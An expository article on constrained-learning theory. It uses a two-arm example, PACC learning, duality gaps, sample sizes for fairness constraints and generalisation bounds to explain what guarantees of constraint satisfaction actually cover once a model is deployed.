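# What constrained-learning theory guarantees about constraint satisfaction in deployment

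## What a constrained-learning guarantee says

In constrained learning, developers train a machine-learning model to do well on one measure while keeping other measures within stated limits. A bank might want the most accurate credit model whose error rates for two groups of applicants differ by at most two percentage points. A company might want the most helpful chatbot whose average harm score stays below a threshold. The measure to improve is the objective, each limit is a constraint, and a model that satisfies every constraint is feasible.

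Theorists have proved that, under certain assumptions, some procedures for this kind of training yield a model, or a related object, that is feasible or nearly so. Many of the theorems cover only the related object, such as an average over all the models that training passed through. But a developer releases one particular model, which people use on whatever cases they bring to it, and that model can lack some of the protection the theorem provides.

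### Constraints and penalties

Most of the theory deals with expected losses. A loss is a number that scores one output on one case, with higher meaning worse, and the expected loss is its average over a probability distribution of cases. Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*, write the general problem as

minimise E₀[ℓ₀(f(x), y)] over the available models f,

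subject to Eᵢ[ℓᵢ(f(x), y)] ≤ cᵢ for every constraint i.

Here x is an input, y the correct answer, ℓᵢ a loss and cᵢ a limit. Each average Eᵢ runs over its own distribution, so a fairness constraint can average over one subgroup of the population and a robustness constraint over inputs that an adversary has altered. Nobody knows these distributions exactly, so developers have to estimate a model's expected harm from samples.

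Instead of imposing a constraint, many practitioners add the unwanted quantity to the objective with a fixed weight and minimise the sum, which is called a fixed penalty or regularisation. The problem then no longer includes a limit on that quantity, and Chamon and Ribeiro (2020) point out in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* that the guarantees of classical learning theory therefore apply to the sum but not to the requirement. With a weight of 1, a total of 0.3 could be an error of 0.3 with no harm, or an error of 0.1 with a harm of 0.2.

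A developer can't always find the right weight by searching, because some problems have none. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), which argues for constraints over penalties, gives a one-line example. Minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ c, where the limit c lies between 0 and 1. The solution is the point where sin x equals c. The penalised sum, cos x + w sin x, is concave on this interval, so its minimum is always at an endpoint. Any weight w below 1 gives x = π/2, which breaks the limit, and any weight above 1 gives x = 0, which satisfies the limit but has the worst possible objective. At w = 1 the two endpoints tie, and the solution between them still doesn't minimise the sum.

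They found a milder version of the problem in a classification task that required an average predicted probability of at least 70% for one class. They tried twenty penalty weights spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or lower, and the six largest raised it to 75% or higher. A method that adjusts the weight during training brought the average to the target for 15 of 20 step sizes from the same grid, with 84% accuracy against 74% for the nearest penalised model. They concede that a finer grid might well contain a weight that works. A penalty may also be the better choice where the quantity is only a preference, since their objection is to using penalties for requirements that nobody meant to trade away.

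### The Lagrangian and the dual problem

The method that adjusts its weights rests on the Lagrangian, which is the objective plus each constraint violation multiplied by a weight. The weight is a multiplier, written λ, and it can never be negative. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, set it out for a minimisation problem as

L(x, λ) = f₀(x) + λ₁f₁(x) + … + λₘfₘ(x),

where f₀ is the objective and fᵢ(x) is the amount by which candidate x exceeds limit i, negative if x stays below it. Fix the multipliers and minimise L over all candidates, feasible or not. The resulting number can never be higher than the true constrained optimum. The reason is short: for a feasible candidate every fᵢ(x) is zero or negative, so the added terms can only pull its score down, and minimising over a wider set of candidates can only pull it down further.

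Every choice of multipliers therefore gives a bound on the value of the constrained problem, and the dual problem is to find the multipliers that give the tightest bound. The difference between that bound and the true optimum is called the duality gap, and strong duality holds when the gap is zero. This is common in convex problems, where a blend of two candidates never scores worse than the average of their separate scores. A convex problem has strong duality if it also meets Slater's condition, which requires that some candidate satisfy every constraint with room to spare. Problems involving neural networks are not convex in the network's parameters, so for them strong duality needs a different argument or fails.

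An algorithm can search for good multipliers by raising each one while the current model violates the corresponding constraint, lowering it while the model has slack, and continuing to train the model on the current Lagrangian. At the optimum of a problem with strong duality, each multiplier is the rate at which the best achievable value improves as its constraint's limit is loosened.

### Two arms and one limit

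A simple example contains much of the difficulty. A decision-maker repeatedly picks one of two options, called arms. Arm A has reward 1 and cost 1, and arm B has reward 0 and cost 0. The expected cost must be at most 0.5. A policy is a single number p, the probability of picking A, and its expected reward and expected cost both equal p. The best feasible policy is therefore p = 0.5, with an expected reward of 0.5.

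The dual route gives the same value. Since the aim is now to maximise, the Lagrangian subtracts the weighted violation, and the dual problem looks for the lowest upper bound:

L(p, λ) = p − λ(p − 0.5) = p(1 − λ) + 0.5λ.

| Multiplier | p that maximises L | Resulting upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| λ < 1 | 1 (always A) | 1 − 0.5λ |
| λ = 1 | every p from 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| λ > 1 | 0 (always B) | 0.5λ |

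The bound is lowest at λ = 1, where it equals the true optimum of 0.5, so the duality gap is zero and the optimal multiplier is 1. Slater's condition holds because always picking B keeps the constrained quantity at 0, which is 0.5 below the limit. The multiplier also equals the rate at which the best achievable reward rises with the limit, since raising the limit from 0.5 to 0.6 would raise that reward from 0.5 to 0.6.

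In the middle row, where the multiplier is optimal, the term with p vanishes and every policy ties. Always picking A, at twice the permitted cost, maximises the Lagrangian as well as the correct answer does. The decision-maker can therefore use the optimal multiplier to find the problem's optimal value and how that value changes with the limit, but not to choose p. Boyd and Vandenberghe's complementary slackness condition does determine p. It requires the product of the optimal multiplier and the violation to be zero, and with λ = 1 that means p = 0.5. An algorithm that only maximises the Lagrangian doesn't use this condition, and in this example it can swing between p = 1 and p = 0 as the multiplier crosses 1.

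Ties like this also arise outside the toy problem. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions. That problem also has no duality gap, yet no fixed weighting of the rewards can ensure that the agent learns to meet both requirements. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests its algorithms on a mirror image of the two-arm problem, where one arm earns reward, the other earns credit towards a required level of 0.7, and the optimum is a 30–70 split.

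All of these require randomising. If the decision-maker had to commit to one arm for good, the only feasible choice would be B, with a value of 0, while the best dual bound would remain 0.5. The gap would be 0.5 even though Slater's condition still holds, because a choice between two isolated options is not a convex problem.

### Samples and sequences

The two-arm problem assumed known rewards and costs. The usual framework for learning from samples is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A class of models is PAC learnable if, for every tolerance ε and failure probability δ, some finite number of samples is enough for an algorithm to find, with probability 1 − δ, a model whose expected loss is within ε of the best in the class, whatever distribution the samples come from. This definition covers only one loss, so a model could meet it for accuracy and still be far over the limit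 on harm. Chamon and Ribeiro therefore added near-feasibility as a second requirement and named the result PACC learning, with the extra C for "constrained".

Decisions that follow one another need one more piece of machinery. In a Markov decision process, an agent finds itself in a state, takes an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy fixes how likely the agent is to take each action in each state. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds costs. In the formulation used in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026), the task is to

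maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ β,

where r is the reward and c the cost at step t, β is the limit, and γ, the discount factor, is a number below 1 that shrinks the weight of later steps. With γ = 0.9 the weights add up to 10, so the two-arm problem played forever would have β = 5. Much of the early interest came from engineering. The standard reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book on CMDPs, and Routledge, its publisher, mentions a single controller that has to keep delays and losses down and throughput up. Some authors, Lu and colleagues among them, prefer a quantity that must stay above a threshold. The mathematics is the same with the sign reversed.

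### Five questions for any guarantee

Two theorems can both conclude that "the constraint is satisfied" and give a user very different protection. Five questions bring out the difference.

1. Which object does the guarantee cover: one model, a mixture of models, or some model that merely exists?
2. Which quantity does it limit: an average, or the outcome in each case?
3. Over which distribution of cases?
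4. With what probability may it fail?
5. With what tolerance, and under which assumptions?

For example, a theorem in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) bounds the expected cumulative cost of a mixture policy, which randomly draws one of the policies saved during training and uses it. The bound applies to the environment in which the agent trained and holds with probability 1 − δ. Under "relaxed feasibility", the expected cost may exceed the constraint's limit by a small ε, while under "strict feasibility" it may not exceed the limit at all.

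A guarantee for a mixture of policies may not hold for the single policy a user deploys. In the two-arm problem, an equal mixture of "always A" and "always B" has an expected cost of exactly 0.5, but a user who draws one policy from it and keeps that policy gets a cost of either 1 or 0. Lu and colleagues object to mixtures because the constraint holds only in expectation over the draw. An existence result is even weaker for the user. Slater's condition, for instance, means that some feasible policy exists, but it doesn't provide a way to find one.

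The correct policy p = 0.5 satisfies its constraint on average but incurs the full loss of 1 in half of all plays. Limiting the loss in those plays requires a different constraint, such as a limit on conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average loss over a chosen worst share of cases, or a pointwise constraint, which caps the loss in each case. Even with a pointwise constraint, Chamon and Ribeiro's learning guarantee excludes a set of cases with probability up to ε.

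If a limit holds under one environment's distribution, a further argument is needed to show that it holds under another's. If the cost of arm A rose to 1.2 after training, p = 0.5 would have an expected cost of 0.6.

The failure probability δ refers to the random sampling of training data. With δ = 0.05, up to 5% of possible training sets may lead to a model outside the tolerance, and the theorem does not limit how far outside. This does not mean that at most 5% of a chatbot's answers are harmful.

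A developer can cancel out the tolerance by training against a tighter limit. If the limit is 0.5 and the tolerance is 0.05, training against 0.45 keeps the true cost at or below 0.5. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) contains a strict guarantee of this type. But a tightened problem may have no feasible policy, so the method has to determine how far the limits can be tightened. That maximum is the Slater constant ζ, the largest margin by which a single policy can satisfy all the constraints, and it is 0.5 in the two-arm problem.

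Under the 2026 theorem, with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, relaxed feasibility takes on the order of SAH³/ε² samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is no more than learning without any constraint. Strict feasibility takes on the order of SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²), so it needs more samples when the limit leaves less room, as measured by ζ. Lowering the limit in the two-arm problem from 0.5 to 0.01 also lowers ζ to 0.01, which multiplies the strict bound by 2,500. Better algorithms probably cannot remove this dependence, because *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022) gives a matching lower bound for the closely related discounted setting.

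### Three sources of error

Even a guarantee with good answers to all five questions depends on how closely a trained model approaches the ideal one. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, split the shortfall into three parts for ordinary, unconstrained learning. Approximation error is the difference between the best model in the chosen class and the best conceivable predictor. Estimation error, which they call statistical error, is the largest difference, across the class, between a model's average loss on the sample and its true expected loss. Optimisation error is the amount by which the trained model's loss on the sample exceeds the lowest that any model in the class could reach. Together they bound the total:

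excess expected loss ≤ approximation error + 2 × estimation error + optimisation error.

Estimation error counts twice because the trained model may look better on the sample than it really is, while the better model that training passed over may look worse than it really is.

All three errors can occur in the two-arm problem. If the available software could represent only p = 0.2 and p = 0.9, the best feasible policy would be p = 0.2, and approximation error would reduce the reward by 0.3. If arm A's cost varied around its mean of 1 and the sample average were 0.9, the policy chosen from the sample would be p = 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. Its true expected cost would also be about 0.56, above the limit of 0.5 because of estimation error alone. An algorithm that stopped at p = 0.6, despite having perfect data and every policy available, would have made an optimisation error.

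Developers cannot reduce all three errors at will. *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (Bottou and Bousquet, 2007) added optimisation error to what had been a two-way trade-off between approximation and estimation errors. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) explains that, on a fixed computing budget, optimising more exactly may require fewer samples or a simpler class of models, and either can raise one of the other errors.

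In a constrained problem, an error can make a solution infeasible as well as reduce its performance. Chamon and colleagues stress that approximation error is also no longer separate from the other errors, because the constraints determine which representable models are allowed. When the choices were p = 0.2 and p = 0.9, the limited class reduced the reward, but the constraint was still satisfied. If the choices had been 0.6 and 0.9, no policy would have been feasible, with any amount of data.

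## Learning to satisfy a constraint from samples

When the sampled cost of arm A was 0.9 instead of 1, the decision-maker chose a policy that exceeded the limit. A larger sample would probably have produced a smaller error. PACC learning is the theory of how large the sample has to be and what a developer can then rely on.

Chamon and Ribeiro extend the PAC definition to constraints as follows. For any ε and δ, an algorithm with enough samples from each distribution must find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a model f in the class that satisfies

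E₀[ℓ₀(f(x), y)] ≤ P* + ε and

Eᵢ[ℓᵢ(f(x), y)] ≤ cᵢ + ε for every constraint i.

P* is the lowest expected objective loss of any feasible model in the class. The first line therefore requires the learned model to be nearly optimal, and the second requires it to be nearly feasible. As in PAC learning, the number of samples has to suffice for every possible distribution.

The obvious algorithm replaces each expectation with a sample average. It discards every model whose average constraint loss on the sample is over the limit, then picks the remaining model with the lowest average objective loss. Its technical name is empirical constrained risk minimisation, referred to here as "the sample rule".

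Chamon and Ribeiro's main theorem on this rule has two parts. For bounded losses, a class is PACC learnable exactly when it is PAC learnable in the ordinary, unconstrained sense, and the sample rule is an algorithm that achieves it. The rule needs

C × (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

samples from each distribution. C is a constant that they leave unspecified, and d is the VC dimension of the class, a measure of its richness: the largest number of cases that its models can sort into two groups in every possible way. For d = 10 and ε = δ = 0.05 the expression comes to about 5,200 × C, and halving the tolerance roughly quadruples it. Unconstrained learning takes a number of samples of the same order, from which they conclude that constraints do not make learning harder. Others took up the result. *Model-Based Domain Generalization* (2021), for example, cites the equivalence of PAC and PACC learnability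 in support of its own method.

Half of the theorem's second part turned out to be wrong.

### Why feasibility carries over

By the law of large numbers, the average harm of a model fixed in advance approaches its expected harm as the sample grows. This guarantee is not enough for a training algorithm, which chooses the model after seeing the sample. Suppose 1,000 models each give harmful answers in 10% of cases, the limit is 5%, and a developer checks 50 answers from each. About 112 models will pass with two or fewer harmful answers, and a rule that selects from the models that passed will select one that exceeds the limit.

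Uniform convergence rules this out. It means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the sample average and the expected loss differ by at most some ζ for all models in the class at once, lucky ones included. The error ζ shrinks as the sample grows. If the selected model meets the limit c on the sample, then

expected loss ≤ sample average + ζ ≤ c + ζ,

and the model is near-feasible. With several constraints the failure probabilities add up, so the developer has to divide δ among them, which costs little because δ enters only through a logarithm.

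This argument assumes almost nothing about training. The conclusion holds even if the algorithm stopped early or reached a poor local minimum, provided that the final model's sample averages are within the limits.

### Why optimality does not

In unconstrained learning, near-optimality follows because the trained model scores at least as well on the sample as the truly best model, which was also a candidate. Under constraints this may be false, because the best feasible model may have slightly exceeded a limit on the sample, in which case the rule discarded it. Chamon and Ribeiro treat near-optimality as an immediate consequence of uniform convergence, and their proof doesn't address this possibility.

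A year later the same two researchers, with two co-authors, published a counterexample. In Chamon and colleagues' example, a model is a pair of numbers (θ₁, θ₂), and the class contains only (1, 1) and (1, 0). The data depend on random numbers τ, uniform between −1/2 and 1/2, and α, uniform between 0 and 1/4. The objective loss is |τ(θ₁ − θ₂)| in half of all cases and αθ₂ in the other half.

For (1, 1) the first kind of loss is always zero and the second averages 1/8, so the expected objective is 1/16. For (1, 0) the second kind is zero and the first averages 1/4, so the expected objective is 1/8. The better model is (1, 1), if the constraints permit it. They are

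E[−θ₁ + τθ₂] ≤ −1 and E[θ₂ − τθ₁] ≤ 1.

Since τ averages zero, these reduce to θ₁ ≥ 1 and θ₂ ≤ 1. Both models satisfy both of them, and P* is 1/16.

The average of τ over a sample is a number τ̄ close to zero. For the model (1, 1), the first constraint becomes −1 + τ̄ ≤ −1, which requires τ̄ ≤ 0, and the second becomes 1 − τ̄ ≤ 1, which requires τ̄ ≥ 0. The model therefore passes only if τ̄ is exactly zero, which has probability zero because τ̄ is a continuous random variable. The model (1, 0) passes on every sample. So the rule almost surely returns (1, 0), with an objective of 1/8, at every sample size, even though τ̄ gets closer to zero as the sample grows.

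The example is contrived in one respect, because both constraints use the same draws of τ. If each constraint had its own independent sample, (1, 1) would pass only when both averages had the right signs, which would happen a quarter of the time. The rule would fail the other three quarters of the time, still far too often for a theorem that guarantees success with probability 1 − δ for any δ.

The returned model (1, 0) satisfies both true constraints, consistent with the feasibility argument, which guarantees satisfaction to within ζ. The example refutes only the claim that the sample rule comes within ε of the best feasible objective, since the rule misses it by 1/16 however many samples it uses. The example does not refute the equivalence of PAC and PACC learnability, because some other rule might have picked (1, 1).

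The failure is worse if (1, 0) is removed from the class. The only model left is truly feasible but almost surely infeasible on the sample, so the rule returns nothing even though the real problem has a solution. Chamon and colleagues warn that this can happen whenever the requirements are stringent.

The first problem does not arise for constraints that must hold in every case. A model that satisfies such a constraint also satisfies it on every sampled case, so the sample cannot rule out the best such model. *Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie and colleagues, 2026) uses this to prove the 2020 claim for that kind of constraint, with near-optimality in the original sense.

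### Moving the sampled limit

Average constraints need a different rule. In the counterexample, the best model lies exactly on its limits, so even a tiny sampling error can make it violate them on the sample. Loosening the sample limits by the estimation error ζ fixes this. With high probability, every truly feasible model then passes, and the usual comparison with the best feasible model works again.

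Fairness researchers had been loosening sampled limits for some time. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) sets its sampled limits so that the true optimum remains feasible on the sample, and *Average Individual Fairness* (2019) doubles the permitted unfairness on the sample for the same reason. In *Distribution-Free Rates in Neyman-Pearson Classification* (2024), Kalan and Kpotufe study the classic constrained problem of missing as few cases of a disease as possible while keeping the false-alarm rate below α. They loosen the sampled limit to α + ε₀/2 and take enough samples for the estimation error to be at most ε₀/2, so the true false-alarm rate is at most α + ε₀.

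Tightening the limit by ζ instead makes the true constraint hold with no excess at all. The same two-step argument covers all three choices:

| Limit on the sample average | Expected constraint loss of the returned model | Objective compares with the best model whose expected constraint loss is at most |
|---|---|---|
| c + ζ (loosened) | at most c + 2ζ | c |
| c (unchanged) | at most c + ζ | c − ζ |
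| c − ζ (tightened) | at most c | c − 2ζ |

In each row, the returned model's expected objective is within 2ζ₀ of the comparison model's, where ζ₀ is the estimation error of the objective. The last column follows from uniform convergence. If a model's expected loss is at most the value in that column, its sample average is within the limit in the first column, so the rule doesn't discard it. The middle row also explains the counterexample, in which both models lie exactly on the first limit. Neither has a margin of ζ, so the row has no comparison model.

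With the loosened limit and enough data to make 2ζ and 2ζ₀ smaller than ε, a developer gets every guarantee in the 2020 definition. PAC and PACC learning are therefore still equivalent for average constraints wherever uniform convergence holds, but the equivalence requires a different rule from the one in the theorem.

This result does not hold under a later definition, in which Chamon and colleagues require the objective to be close to P* from both sides, so a model also may not be much better than the best feasible one. Suppose the limit on harm is 0.5. Model A has an error of 0.3 and a harm of 0.4, and model B has an error of 0.1 and a harm of 0.5001. The best feasible error is then 0.3, but it would be 0.1 if B's harm were exactly 0.5. B is acceptable in both cases under the one-sided definition, whereas the two-sided definition requires A in the first case and B in the second. Telling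 0.5 from 0.5001 takes on the order of 100 million samples, and the difference could be smaller still, so no fixed sample size is enough for every distribution.

Boero and colleagues call the one-sided notion weaker and want the lower bound as well, because without it nobody can certify that the result approaches the true constrained optimum. They have a fair point about estimating P*, but the lower bound matters less to a developer who has already accepted a tolerance on harm and gets a more accurate model than expected. The two-sided version usually includes a fixed extra error in the objective, which makes it near-PACC learning. Theorems about the dual problem take this form.

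Tightening the constraint worsens the objective. When strong duality holds, the multiplier times the amount of tightening is a good estimate of how much. In the two-arm problem the multiplier is 1, so with ζ = 0.05 the decision-maker gives up at most 0.1 of reward: 0.05 from the tighter limit and up to 0.05 more if the sample cost is higher than the true cost. *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning* (2018), a forerunner of PACC learning, allows for this loss in the relaxed version of its definition. The learner has to meet the stated fairness level but only has to compete in accuracy with models that meet a stricter one.

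For the disease-screening problem, Kalan and Kpotufe prove that the excess in missed cases is of order √(d/n) in the worst case, ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the VC dimension of the class of tests and n is the number of samples from people with the disease. They prove that no method can improve on this worst-case rate for any class with a VC dimension of 3 or more. This lower bound also applies to learners that must meet the false-alarm limit exactly. Some very simple classes need less data. If every available test is a threshold on a single score and the scores of healthy people are known, the learner can often choose the lowest threshold that the limit permits, without any samples from people with the disease.

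### How large the error is

All of this is useful only if ζ is small. Chamon and colleagues give a formula for it in terms of the VC dimension. For losses between 0 and 1 and N samples,

ζ = √( [1 + log(4(2N)ᵈ/δ)] / N ).

For a class with d = 10, a million samples give an error of about 0.012 at δ = 0.05, which is small enough for many purposes. For neural networks, the VC dimension grows with the number of parameters, and a value of a million is modest by current standards. With d and N both equal to a million, the dominant term is log(2,000,000), about 14.5, and its square root is 3.8. If the measured harm rate is 0.05, the upper bound on the true rate is then 3.85. Theorists call this bound vacuous because a harm rate can never exceed 1 anyway.

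About 17 million samples would bring the error down to 1, the point at which the bound starts to rule anything out. An error of 0.05 would take about 9.5 billion samples from each distribution used in a constraint. Tightening the limit can't help either, because subtracting 3.8 from 0.05 gives a negative limit, which no model can meet.

A vacuous bound is not evidence that a model breaks its constraint, because the bound covers the worst case over all distributions and all models in the class, and real training may be far from that. Chamon and Ribeiro trained a small network to predict incomes from census data under the constraint that reversing a person's gender should not change the prediction. The constraint held for over 99% of test cases, compared with around 92% for the same network trained without it. The evidence that the constraint held came from the test set rather than from the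 bound on the class.

### Newer bounds for large networks

Compression bounds improve on the VC dimension by counting only what a network did learn, rather than everything it could have learned. If a developer can describe the trained model in C bits, at most 2ᶜ models have descriptions of that length. With fewer possible models, it is less likely that one does well on the samples by chance. According to *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025), Lotfi and colleagues obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for large language models this way in 2024, using extreme compression.

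Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, extended the approach to billion-parameter models trained by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. Only the change from the original model counts towards C. For a score between 0 and 1, m training prompts and n generated answers per prompt, the expected score is at least the sample average minus

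(1 + 1/√n) × √( [C log 2 + 2 log C + log(2/δ)] / 2m ).

With 10,000 prompts, δ = 0.05 and many answers per prompt, the margin in the bound is about 0.064 for a change of 100 bits, but 5.9 for a change of a million bits, which makes the bound vacuous again. The change therefore has to be tiny for the bound to be useful. To get such a change, a large "teacher" update was first trained without restrictions. A far smaller update, with as few as one adjustable number, was then trained to imitate it, and the result was rounded. The small updates were on average 14,796 times more compressible than the teacher updates and kept 84–97% of their performance. The guaranteed accuracy was within 6–11% of the measured accuracy.

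This is real progress from an error of 3.8, and the result can be extended to constraints. The theorem works for any bounded score, so the score could measure the absence of harm. It also holds for all candidate updates at once, however the developer found them. However, if the margin for harm were of similar size, a model that gave no harmful answers on the training prompts would only be guaranteed a harm rate of at most around 6–11%. That might satisfy a limit of 20% but not one of 1%. The guarantee also covers only the compressed model, so a developer who released the more capable teacher instead would have no guarantee.

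"Non-vacuous" can be an even lower standard than this. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) applies the term to any bound on prediction loss that beats random guessing among the possible next tokens. The bound is 14.84 bits for GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters), against 15.62 for guessing, and 13.60 bits for Gemma-2B (2 billion), against 17.97. These bounds used 200,000 calibration samples. With 32,000, the bound for GPT-2 Small rose to 20.11 bits, worse than guessing. Bounds this loose cannot guarantee that a model satisfies a constraint whose limit is close to its actual loss.

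Uniform bounds explain why constraints can generalise, but so far they rarely certify that a particular large network satisfies a strict constraint. Zhu and colleagues also show that the complexity term disappears on data that did not influence the choice of model, so testing a finished model on fresh cases can give a much tighter bound.

### Constraints on small groups

The sample size in these formulas is the number of cases that bear on the particular constraint. If a fairness constraint averages over one group, only that group's cases count. Chamon and colleagues warn that this may make it impossible to impose requirements at all, especially for groups that are a minority in the sample.

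Suppose that the bank with the two-point limit on the gap between two groups' error rates has 100,000 past applications, 1,000 of them from the smaller group. In *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* the estimation error for a group with n cases is

2R + 2/√n + √(log(2/δ)/2n),

where R is the Rademacher complexity of the class, which measures how well its models can fit random noise on a sample of that size. Even if the class is so simple that R is practically zero, the error at δ = 0.05 is about 0.011 for the large group and 0.106 for the small one. The constraint concerns the difference between the groups, so the two errors add up to nearly 12 percentage points, six times the limit that the bank wants to enforce. To be sure of strict feasibility the bank would have to tighten a limit of 2 points by 12, which is impossible.

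Reducing the small group's error to one percentage point would take about 113,000 applications from that group. With the group making up 1% of applications, the bank would have to collect over 11 million in all.

Some constraints apply to plentiful data. In disease screening, the limit on false alarms applies to healthy people, who are plentiful, and the few patients affect only the objective. Kalan and Kpotufe therefore treat the healthy population as known in part of their analysis. Fairness constraints tend to apply to scarce data, since the groups they are meant to protect are often small.

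When data are scarce, Chamon and colleagues recommend simpler models and looser constraints, because both generalise better. Loosening the constraint for a minority group is awkward, because the people with the least data would get the weakest protection. Collecting more data from that group avoids this. PACC learning requires enough samples from each distribution, but not in proportion to the population, so the bank can gather extra applications from the small group alone, as long as they are representative of it.

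## Solving the dual problem with a neural network

The sample rule and its loosened or tightened versions are hard to carry out with a neural network. Each requires finding the best network among those that meet the limits on the sample, and developers have no practical way to search only those networks. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts the network's parameters in small steps to lower a single number, and it does not by itself keep the network within several limits at once.

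The dual problem is easier to work with. For fixed multipliers the Lagrangian is a single number, so a developer can minimise it as if it were any other training loss. Chamon and colleagues therefore study the empirical dual problem, in which sample averages replace the unknown expectations:

D̂ = maximum over λ ≥ 0 of the minimum over θ of L̂(θ, λ).

θ denotes the network's parameters, λ the multipliers, and L̂ the Lagrangian computed from the sample. The dual value may be far below the constrained optimum when the problem isn't convex.

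### Parameters and functions

Squared error and cross-entropy, the standard losses for predicting numbers and categories, are convex in a model's outputs but usually not in its parameters. For example, take a very small network, f(x) = abx, with parameters a and b. The settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give f(x) = x, but the setting halfway between them, (0, 0), gives 0 for every input. If the right answer is x, the loss is higher at the midpoint than at either end, which can't happen when a loss is convex in the parameters.

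Averaging the networks' outputs instead of their parameters avoids this problem, because the average of the two perfect networks' outputs is again x. Chamon and colleagues therefore compare the network problem with an idealised one, in which the developer may choose any function in the closed convex hull of the network class. The hull contains all weighted averages of the networks' outputs and the limits of such averages. The idealised problem can't be solved on a computer, but it has no duality gap under conditions that the network problem doesn't meet. The theory then bounds the error from returning to actual networks, and then the error from using samples.

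### Strong duality over functions

With convex losses, the function problem is convex, and Slater's condition gives strong duality. But many requirements concern error rates, which are not convex even in the outputs, because a prediction counts as positive or negative depending on which side of a cut-off the score falls. For these cases, Chamon and colleagues use a second set of conditions: the number of possible labels is finite, the distribution of inputs for each label is non-atomic, and the hull is decomposable.

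A distribution is non-atomic if no single input has positive probability. A class of functions is decomposable if using one of its functions on any region of inputs and another everywhere else always gives a function in the class.

The two-arm problem illustrates how this helps. When the decision-maker had to commit to one arm, the duality gap was 0.5. If every decision instead comes with an irrelevant number x, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the rule "pick A if x is below 0.5, otherwise B" combines "always A" and "always B" without a coin toss. Its expected cost is exactly 0.5, and the gap disappears. If x could take only three equally likely values, the best feasible rule would pick A for one of them, with a reward of 1/3, and a gap of 1/6 would remain. Data made up only of categories has atoms like these three values.

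Real problems have several losses, and the splice has to blend them all in the same proportion. Lyapunov's convexity theorem guarantees that this is possible: for any two functions and any share, such as 30%, some region of inputs contains exactly that share of every loss of both functions, for each label. Using the first function on this region and the second elsewhere gives 30% of the first function's expected losses plus 70% of the second's.

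The set of achievable combinations of objective and constraint losses is therefore convex in the sense that duality requires, even though the losses are not. We can plot each function's objective loss against its constraint loss and add every point that is no better on either loss. The best feasible point lies on the edge of the resulting set, so a straight line passes through it with the whole set on one side. The steepness of this line is the optimal multiplier. Slater's condition rules out a vertical line, which would correspond to an infinite multiplier.

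### From functions back to networks

For every function in the hull, some network's output differs from the function's by at most ν on average, where ν is the approximation error. The constant M is the largest rate at which any loss can change with the output. Replacing a function with its nearest network therefore changes each expected loss by at most Mν.

That change could push a network over a limit. In their proof, Chamon and colleagues therefore tighten every limit by Mν and solve the function problem with these stricter limits. The network nearest to the solution then satisfies the original limits, and its objective is at most Mν worse than the function's. The tightening itself affects the value by at most Mν for each unit of multiplier. If P* is the best value of any feasible network, D the value of the dual problem with exact expectations and Λ the sum of the multipliers in the tightened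 problem, then

P* − (1 + Λ)Mν ≤ D ≤ P*.

For error rates, the requirement on ν is stricter than it looks. If a decomposable class contains the functions "always 0" and "always 1", it also contains every pattern of alternating stripes of 0 and 1, however fine. A network of fixed size can follow only a limited number of stripes. On a much finer pattern, its output is roughly constant across neighbouring stripes, so if its outputs lie between 0 and 1, its average error is about 0.5. ν would therefore be at least 0.5, which is too large for a useful bound.

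The published assumption is stronger than the proof requires. The proof uses the approximation for only one function, the solution of the tightened problem, so it is enough for the network to come close to that function, which may be far smoother than the worst function in the class.

*Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* (Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias, 2026) explains that strong duality without convex losses favours very large classes, while learning from samples favours small ones. Earlier theorems used one fixed class for both purposes, which left an error that no amount of data removes. This error is why the guarantees are near-PACC instead of PACC.

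Rahimi and colleagues instead use kernel models, which make predictions from similarities between inputs, and allow more complex models as the sample grows. Their dual method learns the optimal value exactly in the limit, but for some problems its feasibility guarantee still allows a residual constraint violation. The theory does not cover neural networks of a fixed size.

### The empirical dual theorem

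The last step replaces expectations with sample averages. If uniform convergence holds with error at most ζ for the objective and every constraint, the exact and sampled Lagrangians differ by at most ζ plus ζ times the sum of the multipliers. The dual values therefore differ by at most (1 + Δ̄)ζ, where Δ̄ is the larger of the multiplier sums in the exact and sampled dual problems.

The theory returns from the hull to networks before introducing samples, so uniform convergence has to hold only for the networks. If samples were introduced first, it would have to hold for the whole hull, which generally has an infinite VC dimension.

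Together the three steps give Theorem 1 of Chamon and colleagues. Let λ̂ be optimal multipliers of the empirical dual problem with m constraints. Under the assumptions above, and with probability at least 1 − (3m + 2)δ, the theorem states that some network θ̂ minimises L̂ at λ̂ and that

|P* − D̂| ≤ (1 + Δ)(Mν + ζ) and

Eᵢ[ℓᵢ(f(x), y)] ≤ cᵢ + ζ for every constraint i,

where f is the network with parameters θ̂. Strictly, each constraint has its own ζᵢ, and ζ is the largest. Δ is the largest sum of multipliers among three dual problems: the exact and sampled ones for networks, and the tightened one for functions. It measures how much the limits restrict performance.

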